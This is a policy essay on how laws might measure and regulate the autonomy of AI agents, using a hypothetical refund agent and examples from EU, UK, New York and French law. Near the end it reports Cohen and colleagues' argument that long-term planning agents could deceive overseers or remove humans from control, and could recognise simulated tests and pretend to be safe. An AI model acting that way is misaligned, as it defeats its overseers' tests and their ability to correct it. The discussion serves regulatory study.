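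The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission department for AI, sole responsibility under the Act for most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The office can order access and explanations, inspect business premises, copy records and appoint outside auditors. It must share its preliminary findings before it decides that a company has broken the rules, and the company has a right to see the file. These safeguards would work well in a dispute over an agenticness score.

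A national authority supervises the refund agent because its software firm rents the model from an unrelated laboratory. The AI Office would supervise a similar agent sold by the laboratory itself. If both authorities applied an agenticness rubric, they would have to compare their scores regularly, or competing products could face different standards.

Staffing is the main practical limit. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. Its introductory text calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge, who are hard to recruit because AI laboratories are hiring the same people. National authorities face the same competition and have far more deployers to supervise.

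The European Commission is seeking contractors for its evaluations of agents. These contractors can supply tests that a regulator could not develop by itself, but a firm that also advises AI laboratories would have a conflict of interest similar to that of a private auditor.

Gujarat's pollution board also had too much to check. It was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and it considered the audit reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, which gave auditors even less reason to measure carefully. A regulator that received an agenticness score from every shop would risk the same outcome, so it should collect only as many scores as it can use.

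### Declared levels and state authorisation for cars

Driving automation offers two models for who classifies a system. SAE International, an engineering organisation, defines six levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. At level 4, the car can reach a safe stop without anyone taking over.

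The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's SAE level based on what it designed the feature to do. According to SAE's standard, no complete set of tests could verify the level. This is a reasonable way for engineers to describe a product, but as a legal threshold it would let a manufacturer avoid duties that start at level 3 by declaring that the driver must always watch the road, even if most drivers don't.

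Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a manufacturer can apply for authorisation, and the government decides whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government makes a yes-or-no decision about a particular feature, so it doesn't have to place every car on a scale. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives in self-driving mode, and that the companies behind the technology are responsible instead. Under a 2018 law, insurers compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

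Authorisation also changes the manufacturer's incentives. Under a law that adds duties at high scores, a company benefits if its system appears less autonomous. In Britain, a manufacturer that wants to sell a self-driving car has to show that the car can drive without a driver's attention, so it has a reason to submit evidence. Officials then have to watch for companies that overstate their cars' autonomy rather than understate it.

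Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents and would shift more liability from users to developers at higher levels. The comparison with cars supports the principle that responsibility should depend partly on control, but it is less useful for measurement. A car model has one main task and thousands of identical copies, whereas the refund agent's task changes with each shop's instructions. An authority that authorised one configuration would have to decide what to do about the other 999.

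Authorisation could still work for a few powerful permissions. A government might let agents make payments above 50,000 euros without human approval only if an authority had tested the software and its safeguards. Providers would apply because they wanted the permission, and the authority would not need to give an overall score to every agent on the market.

### Combined schemes for the refund agent

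Suppose 1,000 shops use the refund agent, and a law requires paid supervision for agents that score above 6. In the cheapest combined scheme, each shop scores its own agent and a regulator re-audits a random 5% of shops each year. The regulator would audit only 50 shops a year, but each shop would be audited only once every 20 years on average. If supervision costs 10,000 euros a year and a shop caught underscoring its agent only has to repay that year's savings, underscoring saves the shop 10,000 euros a year for an expected repayment of 500. The scheme therefore depends on penalties for deliberate misclassification.

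Penalties require proof, which is difficult to get when scores are imprecise. Suppose a shop's score and the re-auditor's both have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. To avoid accusing more than 5% of the honest shops it re-audits, the regulator could act only when the re-auditor's score is at least 2.3 points higher. A shop that deliberately took one point off its score would then escape in 83% of re-audits. The regulator can detect a biased auditor by comparing many audits, but it usually has only one for each shop.

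The same random checks work better if the shops declare facts. The form could ask for the highest refund the agent can pay alone, its daily total, whether the scaffold blocks larger payments, and how many planted false claims the clerk rejected. The re-auditor could check most of these answers against the settings and payment records, and only the clerk's result would vary by chance.

Measuring behaviour requires a different arrangement, because neither the shop nor the settings file can show how the agent reacts to a blocked payment. The provider could run behavioural tests on the standard configuration and submit the results. The regulator would then assign an assessor to repeat some of the tests on the same frozen version, and would pay the assessor from a pool funded by all providers. This would prevent the provider from picking a lenient assessor or threatening to replace a strict one.

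Under the EU's new rules, when a system supervised by the AI Office needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, but the provider pays that body directly. A pool funded by providers would remove this direct payment. Providers might object to paying for their competitors' assessments, so each could contribute according to the number and complexity of its products.

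As a rough illustration, auditing all 1,000 shops individually at 3,000 euros each would cost 3 million euros. If an assessor instead tested the standard product for 30,000 euros and the regulator checked the declared facts at 50 shops for 1,000 euros each, the total would be 80,000 euros, or 80 euros per shop, plus the time that shops spend on their forms. Shops that write their own instructions would need additional tests, which would eliminate most of the saving if several hundred shops needed them.

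To draw a random sample, the regulator would also need to know which shops use the agent. The EU database won't help because the refund agent isn't in it. The provider has a customer list, so the law could require it to register its business customers confidentially. Shops that build their own agents would have to register themselves, and the regulator would probably miss some of them.

Responsibility for mistakes can be divided in the same way as the work. The software firm would be responsible for the test results and for telling shops which limits the scaffold enforces. The shop would be responsible for its declared settings and for reporting changes. An assessor that signed off on tests it never ran could lose its approval. If everyone did their work properly and two assessors still disagreed about the agent's behaviour, the regulator would have to decide and give reasons that the shop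 could challenge.

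## How deployments can be arranged to score below a threshold

A shop can declare every setting of its refund agent truthfully and still choose those settings to get a low score. Legislators sometimes want shops to do this. Suppose a law requires paid supervision for any agent that can make payments above 200 euros without approval, and a shop lowers its agent's limit from 500 euros to 200, so that a clerk must approve anything larger. The change reduces the risk and justifies the exemption if the clerk checks those refunds carefully, but if she approves them all without reading them, the shop gets a lower score without reducing the risk.

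### Telling a lower risk from a lower score

An assessor can tell the two apart by checking whether outcomes change when the measured feature changes. Suppose the shop disables payments and sends the agent 100 false claims for refunds of between 200 and 500 euros, and the agent tries to pay 30 of them. All 30 payments would have gone through under the old limit, but under the new one the clerk reviews them first. If she rejects 24, only six false claims succeed, so the risk has fallen along with the score. If she rejects three, 27 still succeed. Her detection rate is then 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 26%, so even at the upper end she would stop only about a quarter of the false claims she reviews.

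The test should also include genuine claims, because a clerk who rejected everything would stop every false claim but also turn away honest customers. The shop should also change one thing at a time. If it installs a better model in the same week, nobody can tell whether the model or the clerk improved the results.

Some safeguards matter only when something goes wrong. A daily cap of 2,000 euros on refunds may have no effect in an ordinary week, but it limits the loss if a fault makes the agent repeat the same refund. An assessor therefore has to simulate such faults before concluding that a safeguard is useless.

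The test doesn't depend on motive, because a shop can add a useless approval step in good faith or reduce the risk when it only wants to escape the duty.

### Forms of threshold avoidance

Adding a nominal approval step is probably the easiest way to lower a system's score for directness of impact. In a system that issues refunds, for example, the scaffold can hold each refund until a clerk clicks to approve it, but experiments on human approval suggest that reviewers let many bad requests through. The settings file shows only that the step exists, so an assessor also needs records of the clerk's reviews and of how often she caught false claims planted as a test.

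A provider can also split one workflow among several agents. For example, one agent could read complaints and recommend refunds, and another could pay whatever the first recommends. The first agent has a lot to decide but can't pay anyone, so it scores low on directness of impact. The second moves money but decides nothing, so it scores low on underspecification. A duty that applied only to systems with high scores on both properties would cover neither agent, even though customers would get the same refunds as before.

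To detect this, an assessor needs to know which agents send output to which others, and needs records that trace individual complaints from the first email to the payment. Splitting the work can be a safeguard if the paying agent checks each order independently. The assessor can test whether it does by sending it unjustified recommendations and counting how many it refuses.

Moving permissions from the agent's account to a person's lowers the score for directness of impact if the assessor looks only at the agent's own permissions. Suppose the shop removes the agent's payment tool and lets the agent operate a browser logged in to the clerk's account. The agent can still pay through the browser, but its own account no longer has the right to pay, and the payment records show the clerk's name. The assessor needs to know the rights of every account the agent can use, and needs logs that distinguish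 the clerk's clicks from the agent's.

A provider can use a disclaimer to lower an agent's score without changing the software. For example, its terms of service might say that customers may use the agent only for routine refunds under fixed rules. An assessor who scored underspecification from the documents would then conclude that the agent has little to decide. A disclaimer can also take a product out of a regulated category, whatever its score. The assessor should compare the disclaimer with the advertising and with a sample of the tasks customers give the agent, and check whether the software blocks the excluded uses.

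The assessor may also test a different configuration from the one in use. A provider could submit a version that pays at most 50 euros and gives up after one failed payment, then sell shops a version that pays 500 euros and keeps retrying all night. The scores for directness of impact and goal persistence would both be too low. The assessor needs a record of the exact model, instructions, tools and limits in the test, and the same record from shops using the system, taken on days the provider didn't choose. Shops change their settings for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith.

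If scores are imprecise, a provider may be able to avoid a duty without changing the agent or its documents, by commissioning several audits and submitting only the lowest score. Suppose a duty applies above 6, auditors' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the agent's true score is 6.5. A single audit has a 31% chance of scoring the agent below the threshold. With three independent audits, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. A regulator could prevent this by requiring providers to register each audit before it starts and report every result.

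### Employers' discretion under New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 largely leaves companies to judge whether it covers them. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement.

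Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports how employers responded in the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

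The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was out of scope, or might have posted the report where the students didn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a rate of non-compliance, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University students. The students who searched for the reports didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

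Published reports were still rare a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all the audits available as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

Employers may also have published mainly favourable results. US discrimination cases often use a rule of thumb that compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* analysed were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market fell below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

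The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller audited that enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which may explain part of the gap.

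The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble detecting non-compliance when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

Shops that scored their own refund agents would have similar discretion, especially if the score depended on how much weight the clerk gave the agent's recommendation. But the New York evidence doesn't show how many employers deliberately avoided the law. A published bias audit can also help someone sue an employer for discrimination, which gave employers a reason to stay silent that might not apply to agenticness scores.

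Some employers actually stopped using software to screen some or all of their applicants. One told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others dropped the tools altogether. But no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so the public can't tell whether hiring became fairer.

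### French firms just below 50 employees

Companies also respond to thresholds that leave less room for interpretation. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and French firms cluster just below that size. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the cost of these rules is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In its economic model, the loss to society is 3.4% of GDP when wages are as inflexible as in France, and 1.3% when wages can fall freely. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain.

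A firm that reports 49 employees may have stayed small by not hiring, or it may have moved some staff into a second company or left them out of its count. A cluster of firms below the threshold doesn't by itself show which of these they did. Similarly, if many shops set their agents' refund limits at exactly 200 euros, a regulator would have to check whether those agents now pay out less without approval or split large refunds into several payments.

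The French case suggests that providers will redesign agents to score below a threshold if the duties above it are expensive enough, but it doesn't show how many would. Avoidance could be more common with software, because a shop can change an agent's payment limit in minutes, whereas a firm that stays small gives up workers it might have wanted.

An agenticness score might not produce such a sharp cluster, however, because a provider can't control an auditor's error the way a firm can stop at exactly 49 employees. If that error had a standard deviation of 1 point and the threshold were 6, a provider would need a true score of about 4.4 to be 95% sure of scoring below the threshold. Some providers might therefore reduce their agents' autonomy more than legislators intended, while others might look for a lenient auditor.

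### Disclaimers and linked agents in the draft EU guidelines

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, a provider can't avoid a high-risk classification just by putting a disclaimer in its terms of service. It has to describe the limits on the system's use clearly and concretely in all its materials. The Commission is particularly likely to treat a high-risk use as intended if that use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable from what the system can do.

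The European Commission would treat several linked AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual in a high-risk use. This explicitly includes agents that act together for such a purpose. Suppose one agent summarises job applications, another compares the summaries with the job description, and a third drafts a shortlist. The provider could not exempt the summarising agent by calling its task preparatory, because its summaries influence the shortlist. An agent that only archives old applications could stay exempt if it is genuinely separate and contributes nothing to the selection.

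The law firm Pinsent Masons published a comment welcoming the rule because it effectively prevents providers from splitting systems artificially. The rule covers only uses on the AI Act's list, so a law based on agenticness would need a similar one. An assessor would then score the refund agent's whole chain, from complaint to payment.

According to the European Commission, a provider also can't make a system with a listed use low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement is relevant only as evidence for the exemption in Article 6(3), for example to show that a task is preparatory. A system that recommends a specific outcome in a case doesn't perform a preparatory task, even if a person makes the final decision.

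This approach removes the reward for a nominal approval step, but it also gives providers no credit in classification for a careful reviewer. That is defensible under the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A law with a threshold for directness of impact couldn't ignore the reviewer, because such a score measures whether a human stands between the agent and its effects.

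### Correction and punishment under Article 80

Under Article 80 of the AI Act, authorities can overrule a provider's claim to the exemption. A provider that misclassified its system must then comply with the high-risk rules whatever its reasons were, but a penalty depends on whether it did so to circumvent those rules.

The provider's written assessment can help to prove that it meant to circumvent the rules. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment must describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, say which condition for exemption applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. If a provider writes that its program merely organises job applications, while its sales staff promise customers that they will never have to read an application again, an authority could use the contradiction as evidence of circumvention. A provider that made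 the same classification because it honestly misunderstood "preparatory" would have to correct it but would not pay a penalty.

A law based on agenticness could use the same division. If an assessor found that a clerk's approval step did nothing, the shop would have to start paying for supervision. It would pay a fine only if the regulator also showed that the shop had added the step to avoid that requirement.

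### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a human formally made the decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA about the data and reasoning behind the score, but it disclosed only its general method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

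The Court rejected that argument for scores on which a lender "draws strongly", because accepting it would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would not count as having made a decision, and the lender usually couldn't explain how the agency calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to an agent whose recommendations a clerk adopts without reading, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. But "draws strongly" has no numerical definition, so an assessor would again have to insert wrong recommendations and count how many the clerk overrules.

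The judgment concerns the rights of people affected by automated decisions, so it doesn't give a general measure of agenticness. Its approach is still useful for assessing an approval step, because the result depends on how much the human relies on the output rather than on who signs the decision.

### Whether anti-avoidance rules undermine the threshold

Broad rules against avoidance can bring back the uncertainty that a numerical threshold was meant to remove. With a limit of 200 euros, a shop knows its duties before it switches the agent on. If the law also covered any arrangement that avoids the limit "in substance", the shop could no longer rely on the number alone.

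One paragraph of the draft EU guidelines treats linked agents as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Another paragraph doesn't repeat that condition. Read literally, it denies the exemption to any listed system that is part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one. The provider of a simple document-sorting program therefore can't tell from the text whether the program would always lose the exemption if it were connected to an agent.

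Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by writing a specific rule for each known form of avoidance. For example, the rules could count all payments for the same complaint together, count the permissions of every account the agent can use, and require a new assessment whenever the configuration in use differs from the one assessed. A shop can check in advance whether it complies with each rule. However, providers would probably find new forms of avoidance, so legislators would have to keep updating the rules.

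A broad rule could cover new arrangements, and companies would accept it more easily if an honest mistake cost them little. Legislators could require a shop to pay for supervision only from the date of reclassification and reserve fines for deliberate avoidance. They could also let the shop ask the regulator for a binding answer before launch. That would restore the shop's certainty but add work for a regulator that may already be short of staff.

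The outcome test would also let companies defend themselves. A shop whose clerk rejects 40 of 50 planted false claims has good evidence that its approval step works, even if a regulator suspects its motives. A small shop might not be able to design such a test, but the provider could supply the false claims and instructions for using them.

The objection that a broad anti-avoidance rule reduces certainty is also weaker for a rubric score than for a payment limit. Auditors often disagree about agents close to the rubric threshold, so a broad rule takes little certainty away from the shops that use those agents. A fixed payment limit provides certainty, so legislators who choose one have more reason to rely on specific anti-avoidance rules.

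## Which legal duties an imprecise score can support

A fixed payment limit gives a shop more certainty than a rubric score, but it covers only one of the things an agent can do. Legislators who want to cover more have to decide whether a score with large errors is good enough. A sceptic could argue that it never is:

1. A legal threshold needs consistent scores.
2. Nobody has shown that agenticness scores are consistent.
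3. No legal duty should therefore depend on them.

The claim about existing scores is correct because no study has tested agreement on all the properties that make up agenticness. A broader study could change this. Some facts that go into a score, such as a payment limit in a settings file, are already easy to agree on.

The claim that a legal threshold needs consistent scores is weaker, because the consistency it needs depends on what a mistake costs.

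### The cost of a mistake under each duty

Suppose a law applies one of these duties to every agent above 6 on a ten-point scale. An auditor could make either kind of mistake about the refund agent:

| Duty | If it applies by mistake | If it is missing by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The shop fills in a form for nothing | The regulator doesn't know about the agent |
| Disclosure | Customers see an unnecessary notice | Customers don't learn that software refused their claim |
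| Logging | The shop pays for storage and keeps more customer data than it needs | Nobody can reconstruct what went wrong |
| Outside audit | The shop pays perhaps 3,000 euros | Faults continue unnoticed |
| Liability for the software firm | The firm pays for an error the shop could have prevented | The shop pays for an error only the firm could have prevented |
| Ban | The shop loses a useful product | A dangerous agent stays in use |

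Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A regulator can delete an unnecessary registration, but after an accident nobody can recover logs that were never kept. This is a reason to set a low score threshold for logging duties.

Legislators can turn these costs into a break-even probability. Let C be the cost of applying the duty to an agent that doesn't need it, and B the net benefit of applying it to one that does. If p is the probability that the agent is above the threshold, the duty is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

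p > C / (B + C)

The table below uses invented costs and benefits. It assumes that auditors' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and that nothing else is known about the agent.

| Duty | C | B | Break-even probability | Measured score at which the duty should start | Chance that it applies to a refund agent with a true score of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 50 euros | 950 euros | 5% | 4.4 | 86% |
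| Outside audit | 3,000 euros | 9,000 euros | 25% | 5.3 | 58% |
| Ban | 95,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 95% | 7.6 | 2% |

The refund agent is below 6, so it doesn't need to be registered. An 86% rate of needless registration is high, but each mistake costs only 50 euros. The same score could support registration and still be too imprecise for a ban. But a severe duty doesn't always need strong evidence. If an agent could cause a catastrophe, B could be so large that even a small probability would justify a ban.

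If a duty is light enough to depend on an imprecise score, legislators may not need the score at all. They could require every agent that can pay out money to register. A score becomes useful when registering all those agents would overwhelm the regulator or burden the operators of thousands of harmless ones.

Insurance could work without a threshold. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) suggests that insurers could set premiums according to an agent's measured agency. If the premium rose by 100 euros a year for each point, a one-point error would change the shop's premium by 100 euros that year, and random errors would tend to cancel out over the years. But insurers would need data linking scores to claims, which the paper doesn't provide.

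### Designs that tolerate error

Legislators can replace the single threshold at 6 with two thresholds. Suppose agents that score between 5 and 7 only have to keep logs, and full supervision starts at 7. The refund agent, with its true score of 5.5, would face full supervision 7% of the time instead of 31%. But an agent with a true score of 6.5, which should have supervision under the original rule, would get it only 31% of the time.

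Using a few wide tiers also reduces mistakes. If each tier covers two points, the refund agent is placed in the correct tier (4 to 6) 62% of the time. With three tiers that meet at 3 and 7, it is placed in the middle tier 93% of the time. However, an agent with a true score of 7 is then hard to classify because its score is on a boundary, and the middle tier includes agents with far more freedom than the refund agent. Tiers work best when duties increase in small steps, so that a mistake leads to some extra record-keeping rather than a full audit.

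A rebuttable presumption lets the company contest the score. Suppose the law presumes that an agent scoring above 6 needs paid supervision. An auditor gives the refund agent a 6.3, and the shop responds with evidence that the software enforces a daily cap and that its clerk rejected 45 of 50 planted false claims. The regulator then lifts the duty. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party with the best access to the evidence, but a small shop might find it cheaper to pay for supervision than to contest the score. It also corrects only scores that are too high, because no shop will contest one that is too low.

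With a safe harbour, shops that use common configurations wouldn't need a score. The regulator could list a refund agent that pays at most 200 euros per complaint and 2,000 euros a day, with software that blocks larger payments until a clerk approves them. A shop that copied these settings would know it was exempt, and an inspector could check the settings quickly. The regulator would have to revise the list if a new model behaved worse within the same limits. Shops would also have less reason to try a safer arrangement that wasn't on the list.

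Finally, a regulator could use scores only to choose which agents to examine. If it considered every agent that scored above 4, it would pick up the refund agent 93% of the time, but the shop would face questions instead of an automatic duty. Staffing limits how many agents a regulator can examine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over frontier models. If a unit of that size assigned two people to each agent for a week, it could examine about 800 agents a year. If 50,000 agents scored above 4, it would reach about one in sixty each year, so it would have to start with the highest scores.

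### The EU's training-compute threshold

The AI Act already uses a crude threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic calculations such as additions or multiplications.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies it to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

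6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. An error of that size matters only for models whose true training compute is between about 0.8 and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can't bring Llama below the threshold. Providers also have early notice because, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* points out, they have to allocate computing resources well before a large training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will.

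The rules provide ways to correct mistakes in both directions. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't create systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based partly on its autonomy. An easy measurement therefore settles most cases, and officials only have to judge the exceptions.

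But training compute is a better measure of a model's size than of its danger. Osogami argues that agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation during use, which the threshold leaves out. That computation would be harder to regulate, partly because an agent can reuse results from one run in another, which makes it unclear what counts as a single run. Training compute is also the same whether a model is used in a chatbot or in an agent that pays out money.

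The threshold is also becoming outdated. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, when tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. An agenticness threshold would also need updating as ordinary products gained more autonomy.

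### Triggers based on use or on a single fact

Legislators can also regulate without a score. The AI Act's high-risk rules depend mainly on a system's use, which providers can usually determine before launch. Interface points out that this approach works for systems confined to one field but becomes harder with general-purpose AI. A list of uses also misses changes within a use. For example, a higher refund limit would raise a graded score but wouldn't change the listed use.

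A law could instead apply based on whether an agent can spend money or act without approval. The proposed Digital Fairness Act takes this approach by covering software that can conclude contracts without human intervention. Even a test this simple can have exceptions. William Fry notes that the proposal's main rules on shopping agents don't apply to financial services, so they would cover an agent that reorders coffee filters but not one that buys investments, although other laws may apply to the investment agent.

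A rule based on a yes-or-no fact also treats very different agents alike. Suppose two agents can each pay 200 euros without approval. One follows a detailed manual, and the other decides for itself what is fair and looks for another way to pay when a payment fails. A graded score could distinguish them by underspecification and goal persistence.

Osogami proposes counting how many actions an agent takes in a row before a human intervenes. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, a regulator could allow 100. The developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami accepts that a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous, but argues that the number of possible dangerous sequences grows with length. An agent with three tools, for example, can use them in 27 possible sequences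 over three steps and 59,049 over ten.

The same growth makes the safety evidence hard to collect, because nobody can test every sequence of 99 actions. The limit could also rise one step at a time until it was far above what regulators would have accepted at the start. And the count depends on how an action is defined. A developer could combine an order lookup, a payment and an email into one tool and report one action instead of three. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, which would stop agents from using up their limit on internal reasoning but wouldn't stop developers from combining actions.

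### Triggers based on resources or on harm

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, regardless of how the agents behave in tests, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers design long-term planning agents to prefer whichever plan the agents expect to serve a goal better over a long period. If humans can withhold such an agent's rewards, it has an incentive to deceive them or remove them from the process.

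Cohen and his co-authors argue that tests are unlikely to reveal that an agent is dangerous. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that a realistic test would give the agent a real chance to escape, while a simulated one would work only until an agent recognised it and pretended to be safe. This is a stronger objection to behavioural scores than poor agreement between auditors, because auditors could all agree on a score that the agent had manipulated.

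The proposal has measurement problems of its own. Cohen called computing power a "crude" indicator of capability and accepted that a ban would cover some harmless systems. He would exempt systems that only imitate humans, but he described the language models of the time as a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning, so assessors might disagree about which ones to exempt. A ban based on resources would also miss a small model with access to a company's entire bank account, even though that model would score high on directness of impact.

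A law can also apply only after an agent has caused harm. A court can then examine a specific event without having to predict anything. But Interface points out that victims may struggle to prove the harm, trace it to one of several companies and show that reasonable care would have prevented it. Few customers would sue over a 45-euro kettle, so a refund agent could wrongly reject thousands of claims without a case reaching court. A graded score could draw attention to such an agent before the losses accumulated.

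These triggers fail in different ways:

| Trigger | How easy it is to check | What it covers | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | Hard, especially near the threshold | Potentially any agent | Add a nominal approval step or find a lenient auditor |
| Listed use | Fairly easy for single-purpose products | Only uses on the list | Describe the product's purpose differently |
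| Payment above a set amount without approval | Easy, if the assessor can see every account | Only agents that can pay | Split payments |
| Number of actions in a row | Easy, once the law defines an action | Agents that run for a long time | Combine several actions into one tool |
| Training compute | Easy for large models | Powerful models, however anyone uses them | Train more efficiently or use more computation after training |
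| Harm | Depends on records and on victims coming forward | Only agents that have already caused harm | Keep poor records |

Legislators can combine triggers to cover some of these gaps. For example, a payment limit could determine which shops must keep logs, and the regulator could use a score to help choose which logs to read.

### Autonomy scales for liability

The strongest case for a graded scale in law concerns liability. In an Interface policy brief, Soder, Smakman, Dunlop and their co-authors would leave liability mainly with the user at levels 1 to 3 of their scale and move more of it to developers at levels 4 and 5. They also think level 5 might justify strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

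They argue that a scale would help courts decide what care to expect from each party, and would reward developers for building in controls. A developer that faced stricter liability at level 5 might require approval for payments to keep its agent at level 3 or 4, but would have less reason to do so if the law didn't distinguish between levels. They would still hold users partly responsible at level 5, because otherwise a shop might use a reckless agent knowing that someone else would pay.

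An imprecise scale is less of a problem for liability than for a duty that applies automatically, because a court hears evidence about one agent and one incident. Each side can challenge the assigned level, and the court can divide responsibility between them. But the same evidence may make the level unnecessary. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, a judge can ask who set the limit and whether anyone could have stopped the payment. An agreed scale would be more useful before an incident, when the shop and the software firm negotiate their contract and buy insurance.

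The paper acknowledges that turning the levels into measurements is a major difficulty. Its scale combines how broad an agent's tasks are, who controls when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. The refund agent has a narrow task, which suggests a low level, but it decides small claims by itself, which suggests a higher one.

Boddy and Joseph avoid part of this problem by treating agency as three dimensions: goal persistence, preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks) and independent operation (how far it can proceed without human oversight). They suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might need high persistence but little independence, while a research assistant could have more independence as long as its preferences stayed flexible. A single autonomy level would not show that difference. Osmond and Jego reject autonomy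 levels altogether.

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring the three dimensions with probes that read a model's internal activations, linked to "agency sliders" that could also adjust those dimensions. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Even if it works, a regulator would have to check that the slider settings in daily use match those in the test, because a provider could turn a slider down for the assessment and up again afterwards.

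Separate scores would let a legislator match each duty to the relevant property. The legislator could, for instance, require more supervision of highly independent agents and test whether highly persistent ones stop on command. But Boddy and Joseph also propose maximum "agency levels", above which developers would have to stop, and they don't explain how to combine the three scores into one level. If regulators simply added them up, a developer could make an agent more independent and stay under the maximum by making it less persistent, even if its persistence had never been a danger.
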